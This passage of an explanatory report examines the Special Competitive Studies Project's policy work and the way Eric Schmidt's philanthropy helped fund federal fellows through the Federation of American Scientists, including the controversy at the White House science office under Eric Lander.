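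Some of SCSP's recommendations require new laws, which seems hard to reconcile with the limits on lobbying by private foundations. An ordinary charity may spend a limited part of its budget on lobbying, but a private foundation that does so owes a 20 percent tax on that spending. The tax rises to 100 percent if the foundation fails to correct the breach.

In general, a conversation with a member of Congress or an aide counts as lobbying only if it expresses a view on specific legislation, which includes bills and concrete proposals that nobody has yet introduced. SCSP can tell an aide that the army has too few officers who understand AI without lobbying, but urging the aide's boss to vote for a bill on the subject is lobbying unless an exception applies.

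One exception covers non-partisan analysis, study or research. SCSP may publish a report that favors a particular law and send it to Congress if the report sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. It may not send the report only to people on one side, or directly urge readers to act on the legislation, for example by contacting their representatives. "Non-partisan" here refers to the quality of the analysis, so having board members from both parties doesn't satisfy the test.

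The other main exception is for technical advice that a committee or other government body requests in writing. The answer must be available to all members of that body, and a request from a single senator is not enough. SCSP staff who testify at a committee's written invitation can give an opinion on a bill if the committee asks for one.

The executive branch can do much of what SCSP wants without a new law, because it decides how the Pentagon buys software, how the CIA uses AI and which chips need an export licence. The ban on lobbying therefore hinders SCSP much less than it would a group whose main aim was to pass a bill.

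In August 2026, four SCSP staff had defence in their titles and four worked in government affairs. On the government affairs team, Brandon Mckee and Jenilee Keefe Singer had both directed legislative affairs for the AI commission. Singer had also worked for the House and Senate committees that handle spending and commerce, and had advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology on AI policy. Natalie Nicolas had worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee on emerging threats, and Sarah Yoon had worked in the commerce secretary's office.

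SCSP describes their careers but not their duties. Their experience suggests that they brief congressional offices on SCSP's reports, keep in touch with the committees that write the yearly defence acts, and arrange requests for testimony and advice. All of this can be legal. Outsiders can't check how carefully SCSP keeps to explaining its recommendations rather than pressing for them, because that depends on what people say in private meetings.

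### A contest with a deadline

SCSP published its first major report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, on September 12, 2022, and Robert Work presented it to reporters that morning. According to a transcript of the briefing, Cyber Media Forum's *Dr. Eric Schmidt, chair of the Board of Advisors, and Robert Work* (2022), Schmidt was due to join by telephone from a plane, having just left Ukraine after a secret private trip.

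The report's central idea was that the years from 2025 to 2030 would decide the contest with China. SCSP expected the world to know by the end of the decade whether open or authoritarian societies would set the terms for new technology. It warned that defeat could cost the United States trillions of dollars. The dates fit the Chinese government's targets, which included leading the world in AI by 2030.

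SCSP divided its work among six panels, on foreign policy, intelligence, defence, the economy, society and future technology platforms. In October 2022 the defence panel published its own interim report, which proposed a strategy called Offset-X. Under this strategy, American forces would use networks, software and closer cooperation between people and machines to make up for China's advantages in numbers and geography. The name recalls the Pentagon's earlier "offset" strategies, the latest of which Work had promoted as deputy secretary of defence.

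In October 2026, SCSP still described its aim as winning the "techno-economic competition between now and 2030". A deadline gives officials a reason to act quickly, but SCSP does not explain in its mission statement how anyone would know in 2030 who had won. The United States could, for example, be ahead in AI models and behind in batteries. SCSP's case for urgency is therefore easier to accept than its claim that one five-year period will decide the competition.

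### Reports, commissions and exhibitions

SCSP's recent reports cover much more than AI. The ten that it featured in October 2026 fall roughly into four groups:

| Subject | Reports |
|---|---|
| Military and intelligence | *AI & the Army Officer Corps* (2026), *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), *Adaptation of War* (2025) |
| Chinese industry and American competitiveness | *Charging Ahead* (2025) and its sequel on Southeast Asia (2026), both on electric vehicles; *China's Space Cowboys* (2025) |
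| Energy and alliances | *U.S. Fusion Supply Chain Report* (2025), *U.S.–India AI & Emerging Technology* (2025) |
| Spread of AI and public opinion | *The Open Frontier* (2026), *American AI Sentiment in 2026* (2026) |

*The Digital Case Officer* is about using AI in espionage. A case officer recruits and handles spies. The report on India proposes a technology agreement between the two governments. *The Open Frontier*, from October 2026, is subtitled "How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race". Diffusion means how widely people and companies use a technology, as opposed to who invents it. SCSP was already interested in this race by May 2026, when Schmidt spoke about Chinese open-source AI at one of its events.

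SCSP has also begun to set up its own commissions. The National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing published a preliminary report in October 2026, with ten findings under four "strategic pillars". It aims to get more robots into American factories, strengthen domestic production and prepare workers for the change. The Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy covers quantum computing, sensing and networks.

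The robotics commission's name could mislead because it closely resembles that of the federal AI commission. SCSP presents the robotics commission as its own bipartisan effort and mentions no act of Congress behind it. A private commission can attract prominent members and publish recommendations, but unlike the AI commission, it can't expect federal departments to lend it staff or answer its proposals.

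Events are a large part of SCSP's work. It has held "AI+" summits since 2024 on how AI combines with other fields, such as robotics and biotechnology, and was advertising one on quantum science in October 2026. At its AI+ Expo in Washington, companies show their technology to officials and the public. Bajraktari and Martijn Rasser, a vice-president who once worked for the CIA, present a live briefing on technology and security twice a week.

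Some of SCSP's work appears under other organisations' names. It gave a grant to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, for a tracker that compares countries' research in critical technologies. In 2023 it worked with the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, on war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

Advanced AI gets less attention in this programme than SCSP's origins might suggest. None of the ten featured titles refers to superintelligence or the danger of losing control of AI systems. Most treat AI as something that armies, spies and industries should adopt. However, SCSP's advisers include Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that AI could match human experts by about 2027 and that the American government would end up running a project to build superintelligence.

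### The International Strategy Forum

By August 2026 SCSP had staff supporting the International Strategy Forum, a fellowship for young people that began at Schmidt Futures. Fellows meet through the year to debate strategy with experts and receive mentoring. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation described the aim as bringing policymakers and experts closer together in a "changing world order".

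In 2021 the Fund spent about two thirds as much on the fellowship as on SCSP. Most of the money paid for the meetings and the people who ran them, since grants to the fellows were small. Two fellows received "impact grants" of $10,000 each in 2021. Grants of $5,000 and $15,000 in 2022 were for research, travel, events or professional development, according to Intellispect.

The forum probably cost less than $2.5 million, since it was not among the four programmes described in the Fund's 2022 return, the smallest of which cost that much. It lets SCSP get to know future officials and advisers early in their careers. Any effect on policy would take years to appear and would be hard to separate from what such ambitious people would have done anyway.

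### From "regulation FOMO" to adoption

In its first newsletter, SCSP warned against regulating AI in haste, calling for a "nuanced approach" and cautioning against "national regulation FOMO" (fear of missing out), according to Tech Transparency Project. SCSP was most likely thinking of the European Union, which had proposed a broad AI law in April 2021, and arguing that the United States should not copy others just to avoid falling behind. The quotation is a fragment chosen by a critic, and it does not show that SCSP opposed all regulation.

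SCSP's later work confirms that it did not. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a political issue, it published a memo on which government body could be given authority over AI. In November 2023, SCSP and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory published a method for identifying "highly consequential" uses of AI. The idea was that regulators should concentrate on the uses with the greatest potential for benefit or harm, instead of treating all AI alike. This case for selective regulation is consistent with the first newsletter.

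SCSP's position in 2026 is less clear. None of its ten featured reports has regulation as its main subject. It still employs a senior director for governance, Rama Elluru, who worked on responsible AI at the commission. But no one on the August 2026 staff list has the society panel in their title, while other staff work on defence, intelligence, fusion and "AI adoption". SCSP has probably moved on to other subjects rather than reversed its view, and its main concern now seems to be getting Americans and their allies to adopt AI faster.

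Some of SCSP's own evidence complicates its push for faster AI adoption. In a survey it published with the polling company Gallup in 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development. SCSP has a practical reason to take this result seriously, because people who distrust AI may be slower to use it.

### Has the government adopted its proposals?

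The evidence of SCSP's access to government is much stronger than the evidence of its effect on policy. Its first Global Emerging Technology Summit, in September 2022, drew the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, the deputy secretaries of defence and state, and the speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi. According to Intellispect, the Schmidt Fund gave the Alliance of Democracies Foundation $200,000 that year for this summit and another in Copenhagen.

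Sullivan announced a change in policy in his speech. He said the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in certain technologies, but that this was no longer enough. In advanced chips, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the Biden administration restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

SCSP gave Sullivan a prominent place to announce the policy, but there is no sign that it supplied the idea. SCSP had published its report only four days before the speech, too late to have shaped rules that officials must already have been drafting. The AI commission had also recommended staying at least two generations ahead in chipmaking, which is close to the standard Sullivan was abandoning.

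SCSP staff have also advised or joined the government. Bajraktari joined the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president, in 2022. Seth Center, a senior policy adviser whom the Fund paid $331,775 that year, became the State Department's deputy envoy for critical and emerging technology in 2023. Such appointments let SCSP's ideas reach officials directly. They also make its influence harder to measure, since an official who once worked for SCSP may share its views for other reasons.

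The evidence lacks a document that connects a particular SCSP proposal to a particular decision. The AI commission has such a document in section 247 of the 2022 defence act, which refers to the commission by name. On its home page, SCSP credits the Rockefeller project with changing Eisenhower's policies but names no law or executive order that came from its own work. A committee report or agency memo that cited an SCSP proposal as its source would be good evidence. Without one, the safest conclusion is that SCSP has kept the commission's network together and continued to raise the commission's concerns with officials, but that SCSP's effect on their decisions is unproven.

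## How did Schmidt money pay for federal officials?

SCSP tries to influence the government from outside, but Schmidt money has also helped pay people working inside it. Schmidt Futures gave money to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the non-profit behind the Day One Project, and FAS placed fellows in temporary federal posts. In December 2022, two investigations each found about two dozen of these fellows. Few of them are known to have worked on AI, and it is unclear how many of their salaries Schmidt funded.

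### The ban on outside pay

Federal law generally forbids people in the executive branch to accept pay for their government work from anyone but the government. The ban, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 209*, covers a whole salary or any contribution to one, and it applies to both the payer and the recipient. Its exceptions include contributions from state and local governments and officials who serve without compensation.

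The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) in effect adds another exception. Congress passed it mainly to strengthen state and local governments, partly by lending them federal staff, and in 1978 opened the scheme to some non-profits. *Governing by Assignment* (2024), by the Stanford legal scholars Cui, Ho and colleagues, found that within about five years federal agencies were using the act to bring in outside staff. Some agencies now depend on it. In 2022, people on IPA assignments filled nearly one in eight full-time posts at the National Science Foundation.

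An agency can give an outsider a temporary federal appointment and pay them a federal salary, or it can borrow them on "detail", which leaves them on their employer's payroll. Agencies nearly always choose a detail, so outside pay is normal under the scheme.

The act is hard to reconcile with the ban. Congress exempted a separate exchange scheme for company employees from section 209 but wrote no such exemption for IPA assignments. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 3374* lists section 209 among the laws that bind a person on detail. Yet the same provision lets an agency borrow someone without reimbursing the employer, which makes sense only if the employer can keep paying them.

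The Office of Government Ethics, which interprets these laws for federal agencies, settled the point in favour of outside pay. *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* (Cusick, 2006), by the office's director at the time, cited informal Justice Department advice that section 209 could not stop a sending employer from paying a salary the IPA specifically allowed it to pay. Cui and colleagues also concluded that outside funding of these posts was lawful.

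Cusick was writing about pay from the sending employer and did not discuss a donor who gives the employer money for a particular person's salary. Such a gift is arguably closer than a general donation to the "contribution" that section 209 forbids. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) evidently thought that donors could pay for posts, because its guide for agencies, *Flexible Hiring Resources for Federal Managers* (2023), named philanthropic institutions as possible funders.

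### The rules for an assignment

The eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* limits the scheme to state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and certain other organisations, so a company cannot send anyone on an IPA assignment. A non-profit such as FAS qualifies only if one of its principal functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The agency receiving the employee checks this against the organisation's founding documents and proof of tax status.

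An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. It may be full-time, part-time or occasional. The agency or the employer can end it at any time, and it ends automatically if the person stops working for the employer. The non-profit can therefore withdraw a fellow if donations for the fellow's salary stop.

The agency and the employer negotiate who pays, and the agency may cover all, some or none of the cost. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, says in *Intergovernment Personnel Act* that the side that benefits more should generally pay more, unless it lacks the resources. By that principle, an agency that gains a full-time expert would normally pay most of the cost, so it needs some justification for paying nothing, such as a tight budget.

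People on detail must follow most of the ethics rules for ordinary federal employees, including limits on gifts. They may not represent others before the government. Unless the agency grants a waiver, they may not work on a particular matter that would directly affect their own finances or their employer's. After they leave, they may never represent anyone else before the government in a specific case, contract or grant on which they did substantial work.

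These rules give only limited protection against a donor's influence. An FAS fellow's employer is FAS, so the conflict rule does not automatically cover the financial interests of FAS's donors. The rule also applies to decisions about specific people, companies or narrow groups, but not to broad policy. For example, a fellow could help write a national research strategy even if many technology companies would benefit.

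Outsiders may also be unable to see a fellow's own investments, because only some posts require a public financial disclosure. Cusick wrote that people whose duties were created for the assignment need not file one, though they may have to give their agency a confidential form.

The rule on earlier employment fits FAS's fellowships least well. A person must have worked for the sending employer in a career position for at least 90 days before an assignment begins, and OPM says the agreement should let them return to their old job or a comparable one. These conditions suit a university that lends a professor to the government for a year, but FAS recruits people specifically for government fellowships, so they may have no earlier FAS job to return to.

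FAS knew about the 90-day rule, which it explained in its guide. It could have employed recruits on other work for three months before sending them to agencies. It could also have avoided the IPA by using Schedule A(r), a hiring authority that lets an agency take on fellows for up to four years. FAS recommended this option in the same guide. FAS therefore did not necessarily pay every "FAS fellow". The written agreement for each IPA assignment records the employer and how the parties share the cost, but agencies do not routinely publish these agreements.

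### From Schmidt Futures to a federal agency

Schmidt Futures was interested in IPA assignments before the Day One Project began. Tom Kalil, its chief innovation officer, called the scheme "very underappreciated" in a 2019 podcast and pointed out that companies could not use it, according to Tech Transparency Project. That ruled out Schmidt Futures, which was a company's brand. But the IPA regulations do not stop a company from funding a non-profit that then sends its own employees on assignment.

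The arrangement worked in four steps:

1. Schmidt Futures gave money to FAS for the Day One Project.
2. FAS found experts through a "talent hub" that it launched in 2021, and employed those who were to go on IPA assignments.
3. An agency chose a fellow, defined the job and signed a written agreement with FAS and the fellow.
4. The fellow worked under the agency's direction, while FAS, the agency or both covered the salary.

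The third step is the main safeguard. Under OPM's guidance, agency managers should initiate and control each assignment, and base it on the two organisations' needs, not the individual's wishes. If managers follow the guidance, a donor cannot simply put someone in a government office.

A donor can still affect which posts exist. FAS told managers in its guide that an assignment could be "cost-neutral" if the employer or a philanthropic funder paid. An agency that could afford only one new employee might choose an accountant, but also accept a clean-energy specialist if someone else paid. Although the agency could have refused, the donor would have influenced what work got done.

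Schmidt Futures was also more closely involved in the Day One Project than an ordinary donor. Tech Transparency Project cited an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* that said Schmidt Futures had "led" the effort to establish the project. Kalil and a colleague, Kumar Garg, spoke at its launch, and Kalil hosted an interview series on its website. The chair of FAS's board, Gilman Louie, had served on the AI commission under Schmidt and led America's Frontier Fund, which the Schmidt Fund supported. Schmidt Futures described itself as "just one of 20 organizations or initiatives" that contributed to the project, which was accurate about the number of funders but played down its own involvement.

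### The two investigations of December 2022

In an investigation published on December 20, 2022, the Tech Transparency Project concluded that FAS had placed at least 24 fellows in the government. The investigators compared current and archived versions of FAS's website and read its 2021 annual report and the fellows' professional biographies. FAS's roster listed 22 people at the time, and archived versions showed two more whom FAS had removed, which probably accounts for the total of 24. FAS had also reported placing ten fellows in 2021, but the investigators could not tell whether those ten were on the later roster.

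Politico followed on December 22 with a report by Alex Thompson that FAS was funding more than two dozen officials in the Biden administration. Thompson had obtained internal White House emails for an article in March, and he also used public material such as the programme of an education summit. The two investigations cover largely the same group of people, so adding their totals would count many of them twice.

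The table combines what they reported about the posts.

| Agency | Reported fellows and work |
|---|---|
| Department of Energy | At least six, on using markets to speed up the move to clean energy |
| Office of Evaluation Sciences, in the General Services Administration | At least six, in a unit that tests how well government programmes work |
| Office of Management and Budget | At least one, on hiring technical staff |
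| Citizenship and Immigration Services, in the Department of Homeland Security | One, on immigration policy and AI |
| Department of Education | At least one, who used the title "Schmidt Impact Fellow" |
| Agriculture, Transportation, Health and Human Services, Federal Trade Commission | Fellows present, but little detail about their work |
| White House science office, Council of Economic Advisers, Council on Environmental Quality | Fellows present; the science office is the most disputed case |

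Only one of the job descriptions, for the immigration fellow, mentions AI. That fellow was to study how immigration policy and AI could advance national security and economic growth, which closely matched the AI commission's call to attract more foreign talent. Other fellows may have worked on AI without FAS advertising it, especially in the White House science office. But the known jobs do not suggest that the programme was mainly meant to carry out Schmidt's AI agenda, since at least half of the 24 posts were in energy or programme evaluation.

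Some later coverage exaggerated the findings. The Washington Times (2022) wrote that FAS funded more than two dozen jobs "in the White House" and that Schmidt Futures covered the fellows' salaries there, but most of the agencies it listed as the fellows' workplaces were outside the White House.

Tech Transparency Project also went further than its evidence when it called the fellows Schmidt's "allies". It identified close ties for five people. Two worked in the White House science office, one was an associate product manager at Schmidt Futures while a fellow, one advised Schmidt Futures, and one had recently held a Schmidt Futures fellowship. It found two more who seemed to have held FAS and Schmidt Futures fellowships at the same time. For most of the others, it showed only that FAS had placed them or that they worked on a subject Schmidt had an interest in.

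The fellow who also worked for Schmidt Futures is a clearer concern. The conflict rule covers the finances of any organisation that employs a person on detail, so for this fellow it would have covered Schmidt Futures as well as FAS. FAS removed the fellow from its online roster between March 23 and March 29, 2022, around the time of Politico's first article. Tech Transparency Project suspected FAS of concealment. The timing is suspicious, but FAS also removed a fellow with no known link to Schmidt a few months later, so it may only have been updating the page.

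Both investigations counted people connected with FAS, whether or not Schmidt paid their salaries. The parent agency of the Office of Evaluation Sciences told Cui and colleagues in 2023 that it fully reimbursed the employers of academics on IPA assignments, at $125,000 or $175,000 a year depending on seniority. If it had the same arrangement with FAS, at least six of the fellows cost FAS and its donors little or nothing.

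### What "under 30 percent" means

One defence of the arrangement was that Schmidt Futures had provided less than 30 percent of the Day One Project's money. How much that matters depends on how FAS used its donations.

Suppose that FAS put every donation into one pool and paid all its fellows from it. Schmidt Futures would then have paid up to 30 percent of each salary. Across 24 posts, that equals

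0.30 × 24 = 7.2,

or about seven full salaries. If the government reimbursed FAS for the six evaluation fellows, only 18 posts would remain for donors to fund, and Schmidt's share would fall to the equivalent of about five.

The figure could also be much higher. The Day One Project's budget covered publishing policy proposals as well as placing fellows. If fellowships took up half of the budget and all of Schmidt's money went to them, Schmidt Futures could have paid for up to 60 percent of the fellowships, or about 14 posts. No public accounts show which case is closest.

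If donors earmarked their gifts, the overall percentage doesn't show who funded a particular post. Schmidt Futures could have contributed 5 percent of the project's money and still paid one official's entire salary. Assessing a possible conflict of interest requires knowing who paid for the person working on a given decision.

With 20 funders, the average share would be 5 percent. If Schmidt Futures gave close to 30 percent, it would have contributed about six times the average, and FAS would have found its money hard to replace.

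### The firewall and the emails

FAS also said that a firewall separated its donors from its fellowships. Under a strict firewall, donors would have no say in which fellows FAS placed, where they went or what they worked on. Pooling donations would make the firewall easier to maintain, because no fellow would depend on a particular donor.

In August 2021, a senior official in the White House science office wrote in an email that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for a named person who was about to join the office as a Day One fellow. Republican senator Grassley (2023) quoted the email from Politico's reporting in a letter asking the science office for its records. Someone in government seems to have known before the fellowship began which donor would pay for this person, which makes a strict firewall hard to believe in at least this case.

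The official may have used the wrong name by mistake, since Politico reported that White House officials sometimes treated FAS and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable. But in the same email, the official mentioned having contacted "FAS/Day One" separately, which suggests they knew the difference. The title "Schmidt Impact Fellow" also points to earmarking, though fellowships are often named after donors who don't choose the fellows.

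The email supports one part of the defence. According to the official, a government department had found the donor, which suggests that officials wanted this person and then looked for money. The email counts against a complete separation of donors and placements, but it does not show that Schmidt Futures proposed the fellow, or that it or Schmidt directed the fellow's work.

Schmidt's spokesperson told Politico that Schmidt had complied with all disclosure requirements and that the fellows worked for the public's benefit. The White House denied that he had influenced policy. In these statements, neither the spokesperson nor the White House explained who had paid for each post.

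### Why nobody could count the posts

In January 2022, two months before Politico's first article, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OPM did not have complete and accurate data on IPA assignments. For its report, *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), GAO compared OPM's database with records from the Departments of Defense and Energy, the General Services Administration and NASA, and reviewed 53 assignment agreements.

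Outside staff on IPA assignments made up less than 1 percent of the civilian workforce at each of the four agencies in every year from 2016 to 2020. GAO mostly treated the program as a useful way to fill gaps in expertise and was not looking for improper influence. Officials at the four agencies listed lower costs among the program's benefits.

GAO recommended that OPM set up a process to collect better data, and OPM refused. It said that agencies generally kept accurate records and that new reporting duties would burden them and could discourage them from using the scheme, according to Federal Times' *Why arent more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022). GAO stood by its recommendation and warned that OPM's database "likely significantly undercounts" the outsiders on assignment.

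The gap dates from 1997, when OPM stopped certifying non-profits itself and requiring a copy of every agreement, and left both tasks to the agencies. This made the scheme quicker to use, but it also meant that no central office would notice if one non-profit was sending staff to ten agencies, or if one donor was funding many of the posts.

Outsiders therefore have to assemble the facts one agency at a time. In response to a freedom-of-information request, the White House science office released a list of 32 IPA assignments it had approved between January 2021 and August 2022. In January 2023, Grassley asked the office for the names, duties and agreements of everyone whose salary FAS had paid in whole or in part. Similar records from every agency, along with FAS's accounts of where each donor's money went, would settle most of the dispute over numbers.

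Cui and colleagues proposed that OPM publish a yearly count of assignments and the average share of the cost each side paid. This would be an improvement, but an average would not show who funded a particular post. Requiring sending employers to name any donor who earmarked money for an assignment would address the problem more directly.

### Since January 2025

The legal route remained open after the Biden administration ended in January 2025. As of June 2026, IPA regulations still let eligible non-profits send staff for up to four years, and OPM had not added any rule about donors who fund the sending employer. The fellows the two investigations counted had started by December 2022, so any IPA assignments among them must end by December 2026 under the four-year limit.

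The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has also continued its fellowships in some form. In the autumn of 2025, it advertised for an AI engineering director at $164,000 a year in *AI/ML Engineering Director Fellow*, a job advertisement with a deadline of October 31. This is evidence that the programme survived, but weaker evidence that it still places many people in federal agencies. In an undated job posting, FAS describes the fellowship as filling roles "across government", which could include states and cities.

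It is even less clear whether Schmidt money still supports the fellowships, because the company behind Schmidt Futures does not have to disclose its gifts.

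## What happened in the White House science office?

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the best-documented case of Schmidt money helping to pay federal staff. Congress set up the office in 1976 to advise the president, and by early 2022 about 140 people worked there. Under its director, Eric Lander, OSTP took on people with ties to Schmidt and sought help from Schmidt Futures with salaries, while its lawyers warned of conflicts of interest. Lander resigned in February 2022 because he had bullied staff. The Schmidt connection became public the next month, and later accounts often conflated the two.

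### Lander's arrival

Lander helped lead the sequencing of the human genome, then founded and ran the Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Massachusetts. Schmidt chaired the institute's board. In 2017 the two men wrote an op-ed calling for more federal money for science, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. Their "blueprint" was the 1945 Endless Frontier report, which had made the case for government research funding after the war. Lander therefore shared one of Schmidt's main policy aims four years before he joined the government, so Schmidt Futures did not need to persuade him of it.

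President Biden announced on January 15, 2021 that he would nominate Lander, who became the first presidential science adviser to sit in the cabinet. Within days Lander was working full-time at the science office, as a paid consultant until the Senate confirmed him at the end of May. Federal law allows this but limits what a consultant may decide.

Rachel Wallace thought Lander was exceeding those limits. She had spent 21 years in the civil service and had become the office's general counsel and chief operating officer in August 2020, under the previous administration. *Whistleblower alleges bullying, ethical lapses at White House science office* (Pager, 2022) reports her allegations that he had hired people and made management decisions before his confirmation, and that he had repeatedly ignored her warnings about the law.

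Wallace first went to the White House Counsel's Office on February 3, 2021, and reported that Lander disparaged staff and disregarded the rules for consultants. She went back in June, alleging that he yelled at minority staff, disrespected female employees and pressed women in particular to return to in-person work. By her account, the office did not reply for four months, then told her it considered the case closed. Her early complaints, as Pager reports them, were about Lander's behaviour and legal authority, and the dispute over Schmidt developed at the same time.

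### The search for outside salaries

Under Lander, the science office tried to have Schmidt's organisation pay some of the office's staff, according to *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of Politico's reporting. The strongest evidence concerns Marc Aidinoff, a historian of science and technology who had advised Biden on domestic and economic policy from 2013 to 2015.

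Aidinoff was the incoming fellow discussed in the August 2021 email. Elaine Ho, the science office's deputy chief of staff for workforce, wrote in it that the Department of Energy had found Schmidt Futures as a funding source for the fellow. She added that Kei Koizumi, another senior official in the office, had "already reached out to Tom", meaning Tom Kalil of Schmidt Futures. This detail comes from posts by the Politico reporter Alex Thompson, which the partisan site Twitchy (2022) reproduced.

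Schmidt Futures later said that it had no control over specific appointments, which may be true. But if Koizumi contacted Kalil about Aidinoff, as the wording suggests, Schmidt Futures' chief innovation officer knew about an individual hire while the money was still being arranged. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that Schmidt Futures simply paid into a common fund and left the rest to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

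Grassley found it unclear why the Department of Energy was involved. One possible reason is that the department took at least six FAS fellows itself, so it had contacts the science office could use.

Aidinoff was an FAS fellow for six weeks, until he became the office's acting chief of staff. The White House later announced that he would keep the job permanently, coordinating the director's work and all the policy divisions.

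Schmidt Futures probably contributed only a small sum toward Aidinoff's first weeks in the office. At the rates one federal agency paid for its academic fellows, six weeks would cost between $14,000 and $20,000, and Schmidt Futures may have covered only part of that. His position is the greater concern, since he was soon running the office day to day. However, he had worked for Biden years earlier, which is reason enough for a Biden White House to want him.

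### Kalil's two jobs

Kalil had worked in the science office before he joined Schmidt Futures. In 2021 he came back for about four months as an unpaid consultant while remaining chief innovation officer at Schmidt Futures. Thompson wrote that "ethical fights" broke out over this in the autumn.

Kalil's White House post was unpaid, so the ban on outside pay did not stop him from keeping his Schmidt Futures salary. But the conflict-of-interest rule would normally have barred him from working on any grant or contract that directly affected his employer's finances.

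That line would have been hard to enforce, because Kalil helped run an organisation that gave money away and the office he was advising wanted some of it. He could have ended up on both sides of the same arrangement. The lawyers' objection is understandable, although there is no evidence that he approved Aidinoff's funding, and it is unclear whether his consultancy had begun when Koizumi contacted him.

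The office's career ethics lawyers seem to have had little support from above. By October 2021, senior officials were mocking them as "rule followers", according to House Oversight Committee Republicans (2022), who relied on a whistleblower. The Republicans' letter does not mention Schmidt, so the mockery may have been about something else.

### Lander resigns

Wallace also complained to White House officials outside the Counsel's Office, and her complaints led to an internal investigation. By her account, officials told her on January 28, 2022, that the investigators had found bullying and exclusionary behaviour by Lander, in breach of the White House's "safe and respectful workplace policy". By then Lander had demoted her to deputy counsel. The investigators found no evidence of discrimination against women and judged her reassignment appropriate.

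Politico reported the findings on February 7, and Lander resigned the same day. Physics World's *Eric Lander resignation leads to controversial split of US presidential science adviser* quoted his resignation letter, in which he said he was "devastated that I caused hurt to past and present colleagues". Biden temporarily split the job between Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and one of Lander's deputies, who took over the office, and Francis Collins, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, who became interim science adviser.

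Wallace believed that Lander had turned on her because she kept raising concerns about Schmidt, according to FedManager's *Lawmakers Urge POTUS to Nominate OSTP Director Amid Ethical Concerns*. Lander's lawyer, Michael Levy, replied that the White House had thoroughly investigated her reassignment and found that Lander had acted lawfully. The White House was investigating its own official, so its finding calls for some caution. But it also upheld her bullying complaint and lost a cabinet member as a result, so it can't have been merely shielding him. Wallace's explanation is plausible but unproven, because she had clashed with Lander over several other things, any of which might have led him to demote her.

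### What Politico reported on March 28, 2022

Thompson's report, "A Google billionaire's fingerprints are all over Biden's science office", appeared seven weeks after the resignation and drew on internal emails and interviews with current and former staff. Its central finding was that more than a dozen officials in the 140-person office "have been associates of Schmidt's", including some of his current and former employees. It also found that Schmidt's charity had indirectly paid the salaries of two staff members. Protect the Public's Trust (2022), a watchdog group of former public servants, quoted both findings in a lawsuit over the office's records.

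An associate, an employee and someone whose salary Schmidt helped to pay are different things. The table separates the connections that Politico reported.

| Connection to Schmidt | People | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Associate | More than a dozen | A past or present tie of some kind |
| Current or former employee | "Some" of the associates | No exact number |
| Salary paid indirectly | Two | Aidinoff and one other, with the money passing through FAS |
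| Unpaid consultant employed by Schmidt Futures | One | Kalil |
| Holder of a fellowship funded by Schmidt Futures | One | The office's lawyers urged this person to withdraw |
| Part-time job at the Broad Institute | Two | Schmidt chaired the board, which does not mean he paid them |

The same person can appear in more than one row. Aidinoff, for example, had also worked for Civis Analytics, a data company that Schmidt helped found.

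The evidence for the salaries is good, because the emails date from the time of the events and Schmidt Futures confirmed in its reply that it gave money to the FAS fund. The claim about "associates" is much less precise. More than a dozen people is about a tenth of the office, but Schmidt had spent years paying for fellowships and chairing government panels on technology, so any office that recruited technology specialists would have hired some people with ties to him. Showing that the share was unusual would require knowing how common such ties were at comparable agencies.

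Wallace was worried about how many of her colleagues had financial ties to Schmidt Futures. She told Politico that she and her fellow lawyers kept finding more of them and grew steadily more uneasy about the organization's influence. She had a grievance against Lander, but it was also her job to notice such ties, and the emails show that she and other lawyers had raised the issue regularly before the press was involved.

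### How the story changed in the retelling

Within a day or two, The Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway* reported that Schmidt and his charity had funded "the payrolls" of science office employees, including the chief of staff. This wording suggests that Schmidt was paying Aidinoff while he was chief of staff, but Aidinoff's fellowship had ended by the time he took on the role.

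A page on the House Republicans' website, *Biden's Science Office Indirectly Funded by Big Tech Foundation* (2022), gave the right number of salaries but described some staff as "on Big Tech's payroll". The money came from the philanthropy of Schmidt, who had stopped advising Google in 2020 but still held shares in its parent company.

A month later, an April 26 entry in House Science Committee Republicans' *Press Releases* said Schmidt's "nonprofit foundation" was paying "several" of the office's employees. Politico had found only two, payments to Aidinoff had stopped months earlier, and Schmidt Futures was the brand of a for-profit company. At a Senate hearing in July, the Republican Roger Wicker spoke of a foundation indirectly paying "staff and consultants". If he meant Kalil, Schmidt Futures was paying Kalil for his job at Schmidt Futures.

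Wallace filed a whistleblower complaint before the Politico report, not after it, as Tech Transparency Project wrote. Pager had described the complaint on March 11, more than two weeks before the report. Tech Transparency Project also wrote that Wallace filed it because of Schmidt Futures' influence, but most of the complaint concerned bullying and retaliation, and outside funding was one allegation among several.

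### What the lawyers allowed and what they stopped

The office's lawyers are known to have intervened against one arrangement, the Schmidt-funded fellowship. Winters, summarising Politico, wrote that they urged the staff member to withdraw from it. They also flagged possible conflicts over Kalil's position and over travel that Schmidt Futures funded. Kalil's consultancy ended after about four months, but it is not clear whether the lawyers ended it.

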